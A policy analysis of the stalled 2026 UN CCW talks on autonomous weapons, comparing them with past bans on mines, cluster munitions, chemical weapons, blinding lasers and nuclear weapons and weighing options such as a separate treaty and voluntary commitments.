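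NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post account of how this happened. American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for roughly 15 hours in a closed session, with about ten lawyers on each side. The Post's sources said the two delegations also removed a provision requiring people to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. That provision isn't in the December draft, so it may have appeared in a later version, or the sources may have meant the milder clause about a person assessing legal obligations.

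Governments that had accepted the report confirmed on the record much of what was deleted, so that evidence is strong, but there is weaker evidence about who deleted it. Austria blamed only "a few delegations", and the Post relied on documents and three unnamed people. Neither the State Department nor Russia's foreign ministry answered the newspaper's questions. But the deletions are consistent with what both governments say they want.

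For AI companies, the loss of "design and development" from the outline may matter most, because a supplier does its work before anyone uses the weapon. An outline that addresses only use leaves responsibility with the soldiers who receive the finished product.

The report still has some value for treaty supporters. All the parties, including Russia and the United States, accepted a definition and affirmed that compliance with the law requires control and human judgment, and that people can't transfer their accountability to a machine. Human Rights Watch considered this a sufficient basis for negotiations. By its count, 76 states wanted to begin them, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

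### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to pass a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons don't bind states. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. The full Assembly votes again later, usually in December.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
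|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' text |
| October 29, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

Support stayed roughly level as the requests became more demanding, but the opposition changed more. The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and against it in 2025. Løvold reports that it voted no again in 2026, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. India had voted no in 2023 but was not among the five in 2026.

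The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty. The resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be voluntary, and voting yes did not commit a state to anything. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument. That is still a large majority of the states that usually take part in the talks.

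### The review conference, November 16 to 21

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On October 23, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. Neither proposal specified which weapons the protocol would ban.

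The first dispute was over observers' right to speak. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes two smaller CCW meetings the week before, which ended without adopting an agenda. Russia insisted that observers speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and that the whole segment stop if any state reported a breach. Russia was targeting the European Union, which often uses its time as an observer to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States and Britain also objected.

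On Monday, November 16, Russia blocked the review conference's agenda. Delegates avoided the procedural veto by continuing in informal sessions closed to the public. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to an NPR report that Stanciuc relays. Schialer's proposal had a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline.

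Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as it changed:

- By Thursday evening, the main parts of Schialer's text were in square brackets, which mark disputed words. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
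- During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia had reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

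The last change of verb may matter less than the noun "instrument", which can mean a set of guidelines, whereas a protocol to the CCW is binding by definition. A committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019, through a resolution sponsored by Russia, was also asked only to "elaborate" a text on cybercrime, but it produced a binding treaty because its mandate called for a convention.

The majority accepted this because, without any mandate, the expert group would have had no further meetings. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they had feared leaving with nothing.

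The United States' share of the blame is hard to judge. The objections on the last night came mainly from Russia. But the United States had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier, and *Swissinfo*, quoted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, named it among the opponents of a mandate for a binding ban. Because Russia refused every compromise, the American delegation didn't have to show whether it would have blocked one alone.

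### Where the other governments stand

Press accounts of the November positions come mostly from unnamed diplomats. Governments' September statements are more reliable, though cautious. In the table, the September statements come from the United Nations transcript, except for Turkey's, which comes from the transcript of September 4. The last column gives Politico's reporting, as relayed by Stanciuc.

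| State | Its own position in September 2026 | Reported position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | A "mutually acceptable mandate", reached by consensus | None reported |
| Britain | A mandate with broad support that preserves the consensus | Resisted binding rules |
| France | Negotiations if possible, otherwise whatever mandate wins consensus | A "hybrid document", partly binding |
| Germany | More work on "a meaningful instrument" | An instrument, but not a binding protocol |
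| India | More deliberation, with no parallel process elsewhere | None reported |
| Israel | More discussion, with the legal form left open | Resisted binding rules |
| Japan | Rules that can command consensus | Resisted binding rules |
| South Korea | Talks that include all the major states | Resisted binding rules |
| Turkey | No step towards a binding instrument | Resisted binding rules |

Turkey was the most explicit, accepting the September report only on the understanding that it creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant human control over a weapon. Turkey also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data, which would make the software even harder to inspect.

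For Britain, Japan and South Korea, the two columns differ but don't contradict each other. In September, all three asked for consensus without rejecting a treaty. Everyone knew that Russia and the United States opposed binding rules, so asking for consensus amounted to accepting that there would be none for now. The reports of outright resistance come from two EU diplomats, who may have described caution as opposition. None of the three countries voted against the October resolution.

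China's statement referred to "consensus-based negotiations" on the next mandate, not on a treaty. That fits its longstanding view that a treaty should wait. Under China's five-trait test, such a treaty would ban little.

France and Germany stand between the two camps. In September they circulated a paper with Belgium and Singapore on possible next steps within the CCW. France and Germany seem to prefer a text that the big military powers might accept, even if it is weaker than one adopted without them.

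Ukraine's position is harder to establish. Ukraine wasn't among the five states that voted no in October, and a protocol like the December draft would still allow the last-stage guidance that Ukrainian pilots use. Ukraine would presumably want Russia bound by the same limits, but Russia can block any limits in the CCW.

### What the 2028 mandate allows

The expert group will continue meeting and report in 2028. It may draft anything from a list of good practices to a complete protocol, as long as the parties agree and the text stays within the law of armed conflict. The conference left it to the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

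The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". It does go further than the previous mandate, which was only for elements of an instrument and not the instrument itself. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement". Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject any mandate that didn't specify its outcome, and Panama had doubted in September that more talks without a negotiating mandate were worth their cost.

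I think the critics are closer to the truth, because any of the 128 parties can still stop a treaty at several points. In the expert group, one state can hold up a paragraph or the group's recommendation that the text should be binding. At the meeting that is supposed to adopt the protocol, one state can block the agenda, as Russia has just done, or the protocol itself. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a special conference on a new protocol. But that conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus.

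Russia and the United States could have let other states negotiate a protocol and declined to join it. They resisted anyway, which suggests they expect a treaty to affect them even if they don't sign it, perhaps because allies would refuse to host the weapons or suppliers would refuse to build them.

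## Have weapons bans worked when major militaries stayed out?

Russia and the United States had some reason to worry about a treaty they wouldn't join. The United States never joined the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines, but for more than two decades it behaved almost like a member. It made no new mines, exported none until 2024 and used them in only one known incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. But this restraint lasted only while American forces had little need for the weapon. Five countries near Russia that had joined the ban left it in the winter of 2025–26 because they thought they might need mines to fight an invasion.

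The table compares six agreements by who joined, how useful the weapon was, whether others could see cheating, and what countries outside the agreement did.

| Agreement | Who joined | Military usefulness | Could others see cheating? | What non-members did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules (1930, 1936) | All the main naval powers | Very high | Yes | Few stayed out; members broke the rules |
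| Chemical weapons (1925, 1993) | Most powers at first, later nearly every state | Low against protected troops | Use, yes; stocks, with inspections | Japan used gas in China; the United States held back |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Most major powers | Low | Partly | No known large-scale use |
| Antipersonnel mines (1997) | Most states, but not the United States, Russia or China | High for a defender on land | Mostly | The United States held back for decades; Russia did not |
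| Cluster munitions (2008) | 112 states, but not the United States, Russia or China | High against spread-out forces | Yes | Some held back until the war in Ukraine |
| Nuclear weapons (2017) | No nuclear-armed state | Very high as a deterrent | Mostly, with inspections | All nine nuclear powers kept their arsenals |

### When the major powers joined

The rules on submarines failed even though every important navy accepted them. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in 1930 that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the passengers and crew were safe. Germany accepted the rule in 1936 and the Soviet Union in 1937. Nobody could hide a breach for long, because ships failed to arrive and survivors talked. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage, concealment, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it or radio for help.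 Germany abandoned the rule in stages after war broke out in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and its submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

A treaty requiring autonomous drones to keep a working radio link would have the same weakness under jamming, so it matters that the UN experts' draft accepted self-deactivation instead.

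The ban on chemical weapons has done much better, but membership doesn't explain its early record. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas, but not its manufacture. Italy had joined and used gas in Ethiopia anyway. Japan and the United States had signed without ratifying. Japan used gas against China, which could not retaliate with gas, while the United States did not use it in battle during the Second World War. Germany and Britain kept large stocks that they never used against each other's troops. Fear of retaliation and the low value of gas against soldiers with masks explain this pattern better than law does.

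The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added a ban on possession and a permanent inspectorate. It has 193 members, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and then used chemical weapons again as a member. Investigators could show this because nerve agents leave traces in soil and blood. Their findings made Syria's denials hard to believe, though the inspectors didn't prevent the attacks.

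Supporters of an early ban on autonomous weapons like the example of blinding lasers best, because governments acted before any army had used them widely. A Chinese state company was already advertising one at arms fairs in 1995. That October, the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. China and Russia joined the ban within a few years, and the United States joined in 2009.

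The ban on blinding lasers required major powers to give up little. It covers only weapons designed to blind, so armies kept the lasers they valued, such as range-finders, target designators and devices that dazzle people temporarily. China's five-trait ban on autonomous weapons would require them to give up just as little. The laser protocol is therefore good evidence that major powers will agree to give up something they don't need, in a forum where each has a veto.

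### Mines before and after 1997

CCW members also discussed mines in the mid-1990s but agreed only on modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to leave that forum and return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The treaty drew 122 signatories in December 1997. Its members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer mines that explode when a person steps on them or trips a wire.

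More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign for the ban, lists only 12 that still make them or won't rule it out, all of them outside the treaty. Four of the 12 (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be active producers. Trade shrank even more. The United States alone exported 4.4 million mines between 1969 and 1992, according to Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997). Human Rights Watch (2024) later described a "virtual end" to transfers worldwide.

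The campaign against landmines and separate national decisions had ended most of the trade in mines before the Ottawa treaty was signed in 1997. The United States stopped its exports in 1992, and when Human Rights Watch wrote its 1997 report, it had found no major exports by any country for more than two years. The treaty probably helped keep the trade from coming back.

The Mine Ban Treaty had a weaker effect on non-members' use of mines. Russia laid mines in Chechnya soon after the treaty took effect, and India and Pakistan mined their border on a huge scale when they came close to war in 2001 and 2002. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, Landmine Monitor found extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, as well as reports of use by Iran and North Korea along their borders. Most of the non-members that held back did not expect a land war near home.

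The United States fits this description. American forces usually fight abroad and on the attack, where mines often endanger them more than they help. Human Rights Watch reported that mines caused about a third of American casualties in both Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Fifteen retired officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that antipersonnel mines were "not essential". The government stayed out of the treaty mainly because of the Korean peninsula, the one place where American troops expected to defend a land border.

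American restraint was also easy to undo because it depended on the president. *Understanding Landmines* (2020), from the Quaker lobby group FCNL, describes how Trump loosened the rules in 2020, Biden tightened them in 2022 and the Pentagon lifted the general prohibition in December 2025. Biden had already made an exception in late 2024, when he announced two shipments of mines to Ukraine. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's new policy lets commanders use mines anywhere in the world if they are "non-persistent", meaning they should disarm or destroy themselves.

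### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode keep killing people for years. A group of states led by Norway negotiated a ban outside the UN in 2007 and 2008. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since then. Mines Action Canada also reports no confirmed production or transfer by a state after it joined. Some members gave up a weapon they had wanted. Britain, for example, had fired cluster munitions in Iraq as recently as 2003.

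When governments asked for exemptions from the ban on cluster munitions, campaigners challenged them to prove that a particular weapon was reliable enough to avoid excessive harm to civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2025). This was their answer to the claim that better engineering would solve the problem. Norwegian People's Aid, a clearance group, had found that about 10 percent of bomblets failed to explode and that a quarter of the self-destructing ones did not work as intended. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise put the burden of proof on the owner, although deminers can count unexploded bomblets more easily than investigators can count a drone's mistakes.

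At least 34 countries have made cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch now counts 18 countries outside the treaty banning them that make them, could make them or haven't formally ruled it out, and cites evidence of recent production in nine countries, including China, Russia, India, Israel and Poland. The United States used them heavily in Iraq in 2003 and then in only one known strike, in Yemen in 2009. In 2008 it promised to stop using the less reliable types within ten years, but the Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017 because it didn't yet have enough replacements.

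The war in Ukraine ended much of the restraint among non-members. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in the summer of 2023, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Human Rights Watch also recorded their use by Iran, Myanmar and Thailand between mid-2025 and mid-2026. According to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026), the State Department told Congress in August 2026 that it planned to deliver almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions. Turkey has also disclosed plans to send some to Ukraine.

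Allies that ban a weapon can make it awkward to use for a country that hasn't. After the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, the United States removed its stocks from Norway and Britain, both members. But Humanity & Inclusion relayed a German television report that American cluster munitions stored at a base in Germany, also a member, were later transported through the country to Ukraine. An ally's objection seems to have had more effect in peacetime than when a friendly country was under attack.

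The nuclear ban has not reduced the arsenals of the countries it was meant to influence. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and more than 70 have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has. All nine have kept or modernised their weapons, and China's stockpile has roughly doubled since the vote. Nuclear powers believe these weapons protect them from invasion or defeat, so disapproval from countries without them counts for little. In 2020, however, the United States urged members to withdraw, which suggests that it saw some danger in the stigma the treaty created.

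The weapons' owners did not want this agreement, and difficulty in catching cheats does not explain its failure. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the strongest verification systems for three types of nuclear agreement have had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems did. Inspectors can count missiles and monitor enrichment plants when the owners agree to let them in.

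### The exits of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first country to leave either of the two humanitarian bans. Its parliament voted 103 to 1 to leave the cluster munitions treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on March 6, 2025. The ICRC said that no state had withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before. Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions* reports that the defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter "when all countries adhere to them". Russia did not adhere to the cluster munitions treaty. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that 47 countries formally condemned Lithuania's withdrawal.

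Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland on February 20. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. Finland wants to acquire a million mines, according to Overton's *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026). Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members told it that the treaty does not allow suspension. Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine was using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

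These governments had seen what mines did in Ukraine. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes the defensive line that Russia built before Ukraine's 2023 offensive, with dense minefields and a length of more than 800 kilometres. The minefields slowed the attackers and held them under artillery and drone fire, and the line played a significant part in stopping the offensive. A small country that expects a larger army to cross its border can hardly ignore this, although its own civilians will live among the mines afterwards.

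The treaty's withdrawal clause also affected when they left. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine was already bound in this way, so its neighbours left while they were still at peace. The clause was meant to stop members from leaving during a war, but it gave members that feared a war a reason to leave early. The CCW has a similar clause with a year's notice, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would probably have the same problem.

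The ban may still have influenced the countries that left. They gave formal notice, explained their reasons and promised to obey the general law of armed conflict. The Baltic countries intend to keep their mines in storage until fighting starts. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. The five countries that left made up about 3 percent of the treaty's 166 members. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that the treaty has 162 members now that Lebanon has joined.

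But those five were among the members most likely to need mines. The ban remains nearly universal among countries that do not expect an invasion, so it restrains countries less than one would expect from the number of members. The other members could do little about the withdrawals. At their meeting in December 2025 they recorded their "regret", which New Zealand and four Latin American states considered too weak.

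The departures also weaken the common argument that frontier states can join a ban without their enemy because stigma will restrain the enemy too. The mine ban had been in force for almost 23 years when Russia launched its full-scale invasion and laid mines across Ukraine. Any state bordering Russia will remember this if it has to decide whether to give up drones that work under jamming.

### Did the companies refuse, or had the orders stopped?

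In 1996 Human Rights Watch began writing to 47 American companies that had made antipersonnel mines, their parts or their delivery systems. It asked each to renounce the business and warned that campaigners would name those that did not. By April 1997, 17 companies had agreed, 17 had refused in writing and 13 had not replied in writing. Two more agreed soon afterwards, and a twentieth, Quantic Industries, changed its mind in 2000, according to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*.

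Motorola was the first to agree, in mid-1996. It promised to do everything reasonably possible not to "knowingly sell" any part intended for a mine, and it sent its subsidiaries a forty-page guideline. The word "knowingly" mattered because the same chips also went into pagers and refrigerators, so Motorola could not always tell which ones would end up in mines. Nvidia has the same problem today with its small computers, some of which turn up in Russian drones.

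The companies that renounced mines gave up very little. Human Rights Watch did not think mines were a significant part of any American company's income. The last contracts ended in November 1996, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy antipersonnel mines before 2005. Multinational Monitor attributed the halt to full American stockpiles. Because the Pentagon had stopped ordering mines, the renunciations withheld almost no capability, which is the measure applied to Claude.

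The companies with the most mine business mostly refused to renounce it. Alliant Techsystems had won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995. Its chief executive replied that the company's self-destructing mines were not to blame for the world's landmine problem. CAPCO, a smaller company, said it would support mines "as deemed necessary by our Government". Raytheon had already sold its mine business but still refused to renounce it, because it did not like to rule things out. Later in 1997 Raytheon bought the defence business of Hughes Aircraft, one of the companies that had agreed to renounce mine work.

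The campaign may still have mattered, despite the timing. Clinton had announced support for a worldwide ban in May 1996, partly under pressure from the same campaigners, and his announcement helped end demand. Companies could also have stayed silent, as 13 did. Those that agreed seem to have valued their reputation more than the chance of future orders, a choice that is easier for a maker of mobile phones than for a company that sells mainly to the Pentagon.

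Textron's decision two decades later had more to do with the market. In August 2016 it announced that it would stop making the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the last cluster munition in production in the United States. The Pentagon had not bought any since 2007, so Textron depended on foreign customers. In May 2016 the Obama administration had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after reports of civilian casualties in Yemen, and in June the House of Representatives rejected a ban on such sales by 216 votes to 204. Textron told investors that the political environment made it hard to get export approval, and did not say that the weapon was wrong.

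The cluster munitions ban probably helped to end production in the United States, which never joined it, by making foreign sales and investment more difficult. Norway's government pension fund had excluded Textron's shares because of cluster munitions, and without the stigma, American politicians would have had less reason to object to these sales in particular. The ban could have this effect because the American military was not asking for more of these weapons.

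When the US military wanted more cluster munitions, it found another supplier. According to Handicap International, Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States in September 2025, nine years after Textron's announcement. The group also sees signs that the United States plans to make its own again. The Pentagon's new policy on mines may soon test the promises of the 1990s too. None of these cases is a close precedent for Anthropic, which refused a customer that wanted more of its product and was willing to punish the company.

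### Three explanations

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives the best-known account of how norms spread. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once about a third of states have accepted the norm, others often join in a "cascade" because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. The mine ban fitted this pattern well at the time. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and twice as many signed it that December.

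Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm needs support from both enough states and "critical states", those without which it can't achieve its purpose. For the landmine ban, the critical states were those that produced or used mines. Finnemore and Sikkink thought France and Britain's decisions to join in 1997 may have set off the cascade of other states joining. They did not consider American membership essential.

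Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth put less weight on persuasion in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they find it, and that an agreement also has to be practical. Agreements are more practical when the line between allowed and forbidden weapons is clear, states can verify compliance, and only a few countries need to cooperate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also warns that arms control is harder when many actors can get the technology and one state's cheating gives others a reason to cheat. Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military AI infeasible but think narrower agreements might work.

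*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), by Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, argues that the campaign against autonomous weapons should not copy the campaigns against mines and blinding lasers. Mines and blinding lasers are particular objects, and campaigners could describe the injuries they cause, whereas autonomy is a function that armies can add to many weapons, including some that hardly anybody objects to. Rosert and Sauer therefore prefer requiring human control to banning a category of weapon. They also doubted that the CCW would produce a binding treaty, and as of the November 2026 conference it had not.

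The three accounts disagree most about what the major powers' absence means. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a large enough group of states can change what counts as respectable, and that some powerful states will follow the norm even if they don't join the treaty. Scharre and Lamberth would expect them to follow it only if the weapon isn't worth much to them. American conduct on mines until 2022 fits both accounts, since the stigma was strong and the need was small. After that, the need grew, and both members and non-members of the treaty turned back to mines even though the stigma hadn't disappeared. This favours Scharre and Lamberth.

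Finnemore and Sikkink's work can also explain part of this. Governments that join a treaty during a norm cascade may care more about their reputation than about the weapon. The Baltic states joined the mine ban late, between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland only in 2012, so these five governments may never have been fully convinced. They are also the members closest to Russia, so it is impossible to tell how much joining late mattered.

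Autonomy is harder to isolate than a mine, as Rosert and Sauer argue, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes mines, so by that definition the mine treaty already bans one kind of autonomous weapon that targets people. The treaty also bans one way of using a weapon that it otherwise allows. Members may keep Claymores, which spray steel balls in one direction, if a soldier sets them off, but may not rig them with a tripwire. A rule that allowed a drone's piloted mode but banned its autonomous mode would be similar, though an inspector can find a tripwire more easily than an autonomous mode.

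### How autonomous weapons compare

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract many members but few of the countries that matter most. The 98 states that supported a binding instrument in November are about half of all states, well above the third that Finnemore and Sikkink thought could start a norm cascade. But the opponents include Russia, the United States, Israel and Turkey, and China would accept only a very narrow ban. The treaty would start with even less support from the leading producers than the mine ban had in 1997, when Britain, France and Italy backed it.

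Autonomous weapons are also more useful than most weapons that states have successfully banned. The United States could give up mines because it had little need for them, but it is now expanding its drone forces. An army whose radio links no longer work would therefore find a ban on all autonomous attacks much like the submarine rules. But armies would give up much less under a treaty that let them keep last-stage guidance and drones that hunt for tanks. Drones that search for individual people are the hardest to judge, because Ukraine has shown how valuable it is to attack infantry from the air, but software may be poor at recognising a soldier who is wounded or surrendering.

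Cheating would be harder to detect than in any of the six earlier cases. Mines stay in the ground, unexploded bomblets can be traced to a factory, and nerve gas leaves evidence in the blood. A drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as a piloted one. The nuclear study reaches a cautiously optimistic conclusion about verifying agreements on AI, but only for development that needs enormous computing power, and a drone's target-recognition program needs very little. Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating the physical features and visible behaviour of AI weapons instead, which supports limits on flight time and area.

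Public horror could make up for some of these weaknesses, as it did for gas, but autonomous weapons have few publicly confirmed victims. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that norms spread most easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain of causes is short. By 1997, photographs of children who had lost legs had shown that mines caused this kind of harm. If an autonomous weapon killed a family by mistake, it might turn people against such weapons in the same way, provided that investigators could show that no pilot was flying it.

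Non-members would most likely behave much as the United States did with mines before 2024. A government that stays outside might avoid autonomous attacks on people in small wars, where it has alternatives and its allies are watching, and might ask for human supervision in most other wars. Its engineers would still develop the software, and its army would keep the option available, as Estonia plans to do by storing mines. The restraint could last for years and save many lives, but the government would probably abandon it in a war it was losing.

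## What can willing states and companies still do without a consensus treaty?

The CCW's experts will report in 2028, and any party can then block a treaty. Meanwhile, supporters can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, rival governments can make narrow promises to each other, Congress can pass a law governing American forces, and AI companies can adopt common limits.

### A separate treaty

Governments have two main ways to start a treaty outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly can vote to call a conference, as it did for the nuclear ban, or one government can invite others to negotiate, as Canada did for mines and Norway did for cluster munitions. Four years before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended moving negotiations out of the CCW because major military powers had repeatedly used its consensus rule to block the majority.

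A General Assembly conference is open to every UN member, including opponents, but it can decide by vote. The nuclear ban treaty took less than seven months from the resolution to the finished text. The committee that handles disarmament has already held its 2026 votes, so a resolution on autonomous weapons would probably have to wait until late 2027. A government that hosted its own talks could start sooner. It could also admit only governments that accept the aim of the talks, as the organisers of the cluster munitions treaty did.

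Supporters could also use the two forums in turn. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. If Russia blocked a good draft in the CCW in 2028, the majority could do the same, though the result would be a new treaty rather than a CCW protocol.

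No government is publicly known to have announced a separate treaty in the two weeks after the conference ended on November 21. Løvold, who publishes with the advocacy group Lex International, wrote that day that states serious about protecting people would now have to act elsewhere. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, had warned earlier that some countries might pursue a "breakaway treaty" if the conference failed. The obvious candidates to start one are the seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, that proposed negotiations in October.

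Willing states and companies can't count on everyone who supports a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating from the experts' text grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. But the 42 had said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". Some will want to see what the new mandate produces, especially since the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign is also losing an ally in António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who called on states to agree a legally binding treaty by 2026 and leaves office at the end of December.

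A separate treaty would bind only its members, but it could make some weapons harder for other countries to use. The mine and cluster munitions treaties forbid members to "assist" anyone in a banned activity. Under a similar clause, a German company could not write software for an American drone that hunts people, and a member's officers could not help plan its attacks. But the cluster munitions treaty expressly lets members fight alongside allies that use these weapons. NATO members would probably insist on the same exception, which would weaken the pressure on the United States.

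### Broad membership or strong rules?

Treaty supporters disagree about how much to give up to bring in the major powers. In November, France tried to keep those powers involved by suggesting a "hybrid document", part binding and part voluntary. Those who favour strong rules can point to how much the experts' text lost in September for the sake of consensus.

The two sides have fought over this before. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The major producers that had stayed out of the full ban agreed in 2008 could accept this, and it would have removed many old and unreliable weapons. About 50 states, mostly members of the full ban, refused because they thought the protocol would legitimise newer cluster munitions. Their refusal protected the stronger norm but left the producers free to use both old and new cluster munitions.

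A full ban and a weaker agreement can exist together, as they do for mines. The United States, Russia, China and India have all accepted the CCW's modest limits on mines, while most other countries accept the full ban. States could likewise negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons that target people while they continue to work on weaker rules in Geneva. However, small foreign ministries would struggle to staff both sets of talks, and Russia could use a separate treaty as an excuse to stall in the CCW.

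If supporters of a separate treaty have to choose between strong rules and more initial members, strong rules seem better, because other states can join later. China, for example, abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but joined in 2020. Strengthening a weak consensus text would require agreement from the governments that weakened it. But this argument applies best to rules that a major power might someday accept. A ban on every autonomous weapon, including drones that hunt tanks when their signals are jammed, would probably attract only countries that don't expect to need such weapons.

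### Voluntary commitments

In 2023, the United States published its own alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, to have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't ban any weapon. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final one left this out.

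The REAIM summits, a separate series held in The Hague, Seoul and then A Coruña, Spain, have produced three more voluntary texts.

| Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

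Reuters reported from A Coruña that the United States and China had declined to sign, while Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine had signed. The text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, testing and training. The Pentagon's directive already requires most of this, so the United States probably refused more because it dislikes international commitments than because it objected to the content.

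The status of the US declaration is unclear. The Trump administration inherited it from President Biden and is not known to have withdrawn it, but has since turned down a similar text and ordered the Pentagon to remove barriers to deploying AI. The declaration may now matter more to the other countries that endorsed it. Officials there can still use it to argue for more testing, although nobody can enforce it.

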